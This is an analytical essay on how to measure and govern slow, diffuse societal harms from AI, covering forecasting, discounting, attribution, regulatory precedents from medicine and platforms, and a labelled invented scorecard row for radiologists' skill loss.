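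Nobody has a comparable chain of steps for trust in the news, so researchers have to ask people for their judgement. Suppose 50 experts forecast trust in 2036 on a 100-point scale, and their median answer is 52 if AI use grows quickly and 58 if it grows slowly. The panel's implied estimate of AI's effect is a loss of six points. This estimate needs to be treated with care, because a world in which AI grows slowly might differ in other ways that could also affect trust, such as being in a recession.

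Experts can also be wrong, and a forecast about 2036 can't be checked for ten years. Organisers therefore add questions that resolve sooner and score the answers, often by squared error, where lower is better. Someone who gave an 80% chance to an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. The organisers can then give more weight to forecasters with good records, though a good record on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accurate long-term forecasts.

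### What a delayed harm counts for today

To compare a harm in 2046 with a benefit in 2026, economists usually discount it, which means counting it for less the later it comes:

value today = loss ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

| A loss of 100 in | Counts today at 2% a year | Counts today at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 82 | 51 |
| 20 years | 67 | 26 |
| 50 years | 37 | 3 |

At an annual discount rate of 7%, a government should spend no more than 26 today to prevent a loss of 100 in twenty years, but at 2% it could spend up to 67. Whether preventing a slow harm seems worthwhile can therefore depend on the rate chosen.

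Part of the choice is technical. Money invested today grows, so a smaller sum now can pay for a larger loss later, and market returns are some guide to how much smaller. But economists often build the rate from a formula that includes ethical judgements:

discount rate = impatience + (aversion to inequality × growth in consumption)

The first term is how much less a harm counts just because it happens later. Many philosophers think it should be zero, or nearly so, because a person's suffering is no less bad for happening in 2046. The second term reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future, so losing a dollar will hurt them less. It depends on a forecast of economic growth and on a judgment about how much less a richer person's dollar should count, which is a question of fairness.

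If impatience is 0.5%, aversion to inequality is 1 and growth is 1.5%, the discount rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 4%, the rate would be 4.5%, and a loss of 100 in twenty years would count as 41 today. Greater optimism about what AI will do for the economy therefore makes its delayed harms count for less. That is reasonable for lost money, but much less so for things that richer people cannot easily buy back, such as a reliable public record or a profession's lost skills.

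The rate has a large effect on Muller's estimate, because greenhouse gases do most of their damage decades later. He prices a ton of carbon dioxide at $190, a figure that the EPA published in 2023 using a rate of 2%. The same EPA report gives $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. With those prices, the total damage from data centres would be about $17 billion or $40 billion instead of $24.6 billion. (Muller himself also tries an older price of $50, which lowers the total to $9.9 billion.)

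### Tracing an effect to AI, a company or a model

A population effect is easier to attribute to AI as a whole than to a single product. The Stack Overflow study could attribute the effect it found to ChatGPT because ChatGPT had a clear release date and, in early 2023, few serious competitors. Similar studies are harder now because several companies release new models every few months, so there is no clear period before and after a release to compare.

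Harm can be attributed to one company when the chain of causes is short. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, a November 2026 study, links a pollution hotspot that crossed state lines to the turbines at one data centre. If the turbines serve only one customer, researchers don't have to divide a whole grid's emissions among its customers.

When many companies cause a harm together, each company's share of it depends on a convention. Suppose ten companies publish articles that lower trust in the news by 10 points, and any one of them alone would have caused the whole fall, so each can say it made no difference. One way to divide the harm is to imagine the companies arriving in a random order and assign each the harm it adds. The first adds 10 points and the others add nothing. Each company has a one in ten chance of being first, so its share is 1 point, which economists call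 its Shapley value. The shares add up to the right total, but they come from a rule for dividing responsibility, and researchers could not discover them in the data.

Courts have faced the same problem with DES, a drug for pregnant women that many American companies sold from the 1940s. It caused cancer in some of the women's daughters many years later, and the daughters often could not find out which company had made the pills. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed them to sue the main manufacturers, each of which would pay according to its share of the market. That worked because the pills were practically identical. Chatbots differ from one another, and under a rule based on market share, a careful developer would pay as much per user as a careless one.

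Attributing harm to one model is harder still. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for harm became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before that rise, but the increase took several months, which does not fit a sudden change of model very well. More vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of the increase.

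A company could measure much of this harm by giving a new model to a random half of its users for a month and comparing the two halves. The comparison would detect the model's effects on users, but not on anyone else.

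## Who should measure these harms and how the results should count

A developer can compare two models across millions of users, but it can't see whether radiologists are getting worse at reading scans or whether people trust the news less. Hospitals and statistical agencies can measure those changes but don't have the chat records. Partly for this reason, people disagree about who should measure these harms. They also disagree about whether the results should affect a model's release.

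### Developers or the places that use AI

The Google DeepMind researchers who proposed evaluating capability, human interaction and systemic impact would divide the work among several groups. Model developers would have the main responsibility for evaluating capability, and companies that build products on a model would test how people use those products. The researchers say governments and other outsiders are often best placed to measure effects on society.

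Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, object to starting with the model because, with few exceptions, nobody can judge its safety without knowing where and how people will use it. A phishing email, for example, may look like any other email about a deadline. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the model never sees, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. It also can't tell whether an essay question is somebody's homework.

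Their argument is mainly about misuse. They exclude over-reliance on flawed legal or medical advice and say that studying models makes sense for that problem. The essay therefore gives less support than its title suggests for assessing slow harms only where people use AI. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting. The evidence on chatbots fits this view better than the view that safety depends only on the model or only on how it is used. ImpactBench scores vary widely, which shows that the model matters, but Anthropic fixed weak replies about suicide mostly by changing its product.

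Narayanan and Kapoor's point about incentives applies more directly to slow harms. A developer that finds a dangerous answer can train the model not to give it. If it finds a harmful use it cannot prevent, it has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, which gives it a reason not to look. They therefore want outsiders to lead tests for such uses. A developer that found its chatbot was weakening a profession's skills would be in much the same position.

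Leaving the measurement to each hospital or school has a different weakness, because each may be too small to detect the harm. Suppose the ten radiologists in a hospital take a yearly test without AI. Each reads 100 scans that contain a tumour, mixed in with healthy ones, and they miss 10% of the tumours. If their true miss rate rises to 12%, the standard error of the change is about 1.4 percentage points, and the hospital has only about a 30% chance of getting a significant result. If 20 such hospitals pool their results, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and they would almost certainly detect the rise. These figures assume that every reading is independent, but one person's readings are not, so the real samples would have to be larger. Somebody also has to organise the pooling, and neither the developer nor any single hospital has much reason to do it.

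### Whether governance should come before scores

Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, doubt that better tests are the right place to start. They argue that social impacts depend on the setting, that some cannot be weighed on a common scale, and that whoever writes the list of harms gains power over which ones count.

Berman and colleagues give the example of a language model that works badly in Indigenous languages. An evaluator would record a performance gap, and the developer could close it by collecting more text in those languages. But some Māori and Aboriginal Australian communities care more about controlling their language data and passing on cultural knowledge than about access to the technology. Collecting more text could therefore improve the score while doing what these communities object to. Berman and colleagues conclude that the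 communities should lead such decisions, and that accountable institutions should exist before evaluators standardise their scores. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, similarly argues against rules that treat an AI system as a fixed object that can be audited at a single moment.

This is a good argument against letting a developer decide how many accuracy points data control is worth, but a weaker one against measuring harms. A community deciding whether its schools should use a chatbot would want to know whether students learn less with it, and Berman and colleagues accept that lists of harms and other evaluation tools can be useful inputs. They leave practical recommendations out of their paper. Their approach also works best when there is a recognisable community to ask. If AI-written articles lower trust in the news everywhere, nearly everyone is affected,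 and no single body represents them all.

### Keeping release tests narrow

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets out the industry's case for leaving most harms out of safety frameworks in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The paper's conditions for including a harm resemble OpenAI's five criteria, though it puts large-scale economic damage at tens of billions of dollars, while OpenAI puts it at hundreds of billions. It argues that companies should match resources to likelihood and impact, and handle risks outside the frameworks through ordinary risk management.

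The Forum also argues that countries broadly agree on the dangers of biological weapons and cyberattacks, whereas culture may affect how people see other AI risks. It considers the agreed dangers better suited to engineering methods such as fixed thresholds. Berman and colleagues start from nearly the same premise, that standard tests are a poor fit for contested social harms. But the Forum concludes that the frameworks should leave these harms out, while Berman and colleagues conclude that the people affected by the harms should have more say over them.

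Another argument for narrow tests is that a test should lead to an action. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form, in which a developer must have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people to work out first what action their test should lead to. Many proposed tests of societal harm would not meet this requirement. For example, it is hard to say what a developer should do on learning that essays have become 5% more alike.

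The worry that a broad agenda would dilute attention to catastrophes has less evidence behind it. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes an attendee at an industry meeting who feared that mixing content moderation with bioweapons would make safety look like a partisan cause. That is a plausible risk to political support. The nearest experiments tested the opposite effect, whether attention to catastrophes reduces concern about present harms. According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed different accounts of AI risk to more than 10,000 people in three experiments, and dramatic warnings did not lower that concern. But people can worry about two things at once more easily than a test team can staff two projects, so the result doesn't settle how evaluators should spend their time.

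Narrow tests are easiest to defend when someone else handles the harms they leave out. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes this as layering, with narrow rules for the most advanced models added on top of existing rules in areas such as housing and consumer protection. Similarly, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice moved fundamental rights out of the main list of systemic risks because they thought companies further down the supply chain should answer for applications that infringe rights.

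The UK made the same division inside its government. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech because his department was dealing with them elsewhere. He named work on AI assurance and a programme that funds solutions to discrimination, but didn't say that either would test the models the institute tests. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to cutting bias from the institute's scope.

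Layering also fails for a harm that belongs to no sector. A medical regulator could examine radiologists' skills, but few countries have a regulator responsible for the diversity of public opinion. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) adds that if "safety" means only future catastrophes, companies can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. There are intermediate options. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would extend thresholds to large-scale societal risks, while *Risk of What* would add psychological harm to safety assessments without trying to cover every undesirable outcome.

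A developer can limit the harms that would block a release and still help measure a broader range, because results have other uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based partly on interviews with 16 experts, ranks gathering evidence to set priorities as the most workable use of evaluations now, followed by investigating a particular model or company, and then licensing before release. Evidence of slow harm is well suited to the first two. But the institute also heard that test results may not change what companies do, and it wants regulators to have the power to block unsafe releases.

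### How medicine regulators find late side effects

Regulators in other fields have had to act on evidence that arrives slowly for decades. A company applying to sell a new medicine has usually tested it on a few thousand people. If a side effect affects 1 person in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case. A trial would need to give the drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance.

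So monitoring continues after approval. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and statisticians compare the reports for one drug with those for others. If 2% of the reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% for other drugs, that is a reason to investigate, even if nobody knows how many people took it. The regulator can then require a study, add a warning, restrict the drug's use or withdraw it.

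Monitoring drugs after approval does lead to action, though slowly. Downing and colleagues (2017) looked at 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public safety notice, at a median of 4.2 years after approval. Most side effects are never reported, however. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% went unreported.

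Voluntary reports are worst at finding an increase in a harm that is already common. The painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks, but many of the people taking it were old enough that a heart attack did not seem unusual. The manufacturer withdrew it after a long randomised trial showed the extra risk. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The FDA has since built a system called Sentinel, which searches insurance and medical records without waiting for someone to report a suspected harm. Loneliness is also common, so a complaints form for chatbots would probably miss a moderate increase in it.

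### Environmental impact statements

Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to study a major project's environmental effects, compare alternatives and invite comments before approving it. The law does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1989. It works through publicity and through lawsuits, in which a court can send a project back if the agency ignored an important effect.

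For many years, federal regulations also told agencies to consider cumulative effects, including those of actions that are "individually minor but collectively significant", which is close to a definition of diffuse harm. The White House council responsible for those regulations withdrew them in 2025, but the law they implemented remains.

The predictions are often poor. Buckley (1991) compared Australian impact statements with what happened and found that their testable numerical predictions were 44% accurate on average. Accuracy was lower where the damage turned out worse than expected. Few predictions could be tested, partly because few projects had suitable monitoring. The statements are also slow to produce. US agencies took an average of 4.5 years to complete those they finished between 2010 and 2018, according to the same White House council. An AI developer that replaces its model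 every six months would release nine in that time.

### Risk assessments for large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest of these precedents to AI. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks every year, including risks to elections, public health and users' mental well-being. They must reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

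The companies write their own assessments. In 2025, a coalition of civil society groups complained that the first published reports contained few measurements to support their claims and little about risks from the platforms' design.

The act has worked faster when a company skipped the assessment. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing whether this could be addictive. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it made a binding promise not to bring them back. The Commission didn't have to wait years for proof that the rewards made people addicted, because launching without an assessment was itself a possible breach.

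### Proposals for AI and their progress

Researchers have proposed several smaller reforms that would fit any of the positions above.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Every benchmark states its blind spots | Voluntary, and only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks do it |
| Developers disclose energy use | EU law requires a record for regulators, but not publication |
| Developers disclose data and moderation labour | No comparable duty in the EU's AI Act |
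| Legal protection for outside researchers | No general law appears to exist |
| Shared repositories of third-party results | Partial |

Yu and colleagues, who counted the 72, want each benchmark to list the risks it leaves out and what it assumes about how a model will be used. The maker of a jailbreak test, for instance, would state that it does not cover manipulation over several messages. This would take very little work. It would produce no new evidence, but readers would be less likely to take a high score as a general assurance of safety.

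Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of most general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption. The EU's AI Office can ask to see this documentation, but outside researchers can't. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* proposes standard reporting templates and automatic tools for reporting energy and computing use, which would make disclosure cheaper for small developers. For labour data, a reporting requirement matters more than tools, because developers rarely report the data and outsiders can't reconstruct it. Reuel and colleagues also warn that compulsory reporting could burden smaller developers and encourage superficial compliance.

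Legal protection, often called a safe harbour, would stop a company from suing or banning a researcher who tests its model in good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would make it conditional on responsible disclosure and on not misusing sensitive information. Companies could offer much of this by contract before any law requires it. They could publish what researchers may test, open a channel for reporting many kinds of harm and promise not to retaliate. For slow harms, though, permission to test a model is less useful than records of how people use it over time. The Digital Services Act's data access rules are a better precedent for sharing such records, but they apply to a chatbot only if it counts as a large platform or search engine.

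The Google DeepMind team published its collection of evaluations in 2023, and Reuel and colleagues released their data on which developers reported what. These partial repositories help people find tests and gaps, but neither would let a reader track one harm across models. Outside audits are also at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted in February 2026 that there were no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their safety frameworks.

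### A specimen scorecard row

The following row is an invented example for one slow harm, the loss of radiologists' skill. It assumes the yearly test and the 20 hospitals described above.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Layer | Human interaction, pooled across hospitals |
| Indicator | Share of tumours that radiologists miss when they read scans without AI |
| Result | Not measured |
| Strength of evidence | Weak: studies of endoscopists, a different group of doctors, disagree |
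| Expected delay | Months to years |
| Who measures it | A professional body, with developers supplying the dates of model updates |
| Finding that triggers a response | The miss rate rises by at least 1 percentage point |
| Response | An inquiry into the cause, and regular practice without AI in the meantime |
| No result by the end of 2027 | The entry changes to "overdue", and the regulator asks why |

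The trigger is 1 point even though the aim is to catch a rise of 2. If the true rise were exactly 2 points, chance would push the measured rise below 2 about half the time, and a 2-point trigger would miss it. With 20 hospitals, a 1-point trigger would catch nearly all such rises and would rarely go off if nothing had changed. Reaching the trigger starts an inquiry, not a ban, because the miss rate could rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The row belongs on a scorecard for a type of product, not a single model, since radiologists will use several models over the years.

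"Not measured" is the most important entry. Suppose a product scores 90 out of 100 for accuracy and 90 for privacy, and nobody has measured its effect on skill. A publisher who assumes no harm would enter 100 for skill and report an average of 93.3. One who drops the indicator would report 90, which is the same as assuming that skill also scores 90. Entering 0 would give 60, lowering the product's average for a harm that may not exist. All three averages rely on a guess about skill. The evidence supports only a range from 60 to 93.3, and the width of that range shows how much the missing study could change the average.

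A scorecard should give the confidence interval alongside the result. If one hospital ran the test alone and found no change, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.6 points better to 2.6 points worse, so the radiologists could be missing a quarter more tumours than before. With 20 hospitals, the interval would shrink to about 0.6 points either way. Printing only "no change" in both cases would hide that difference.
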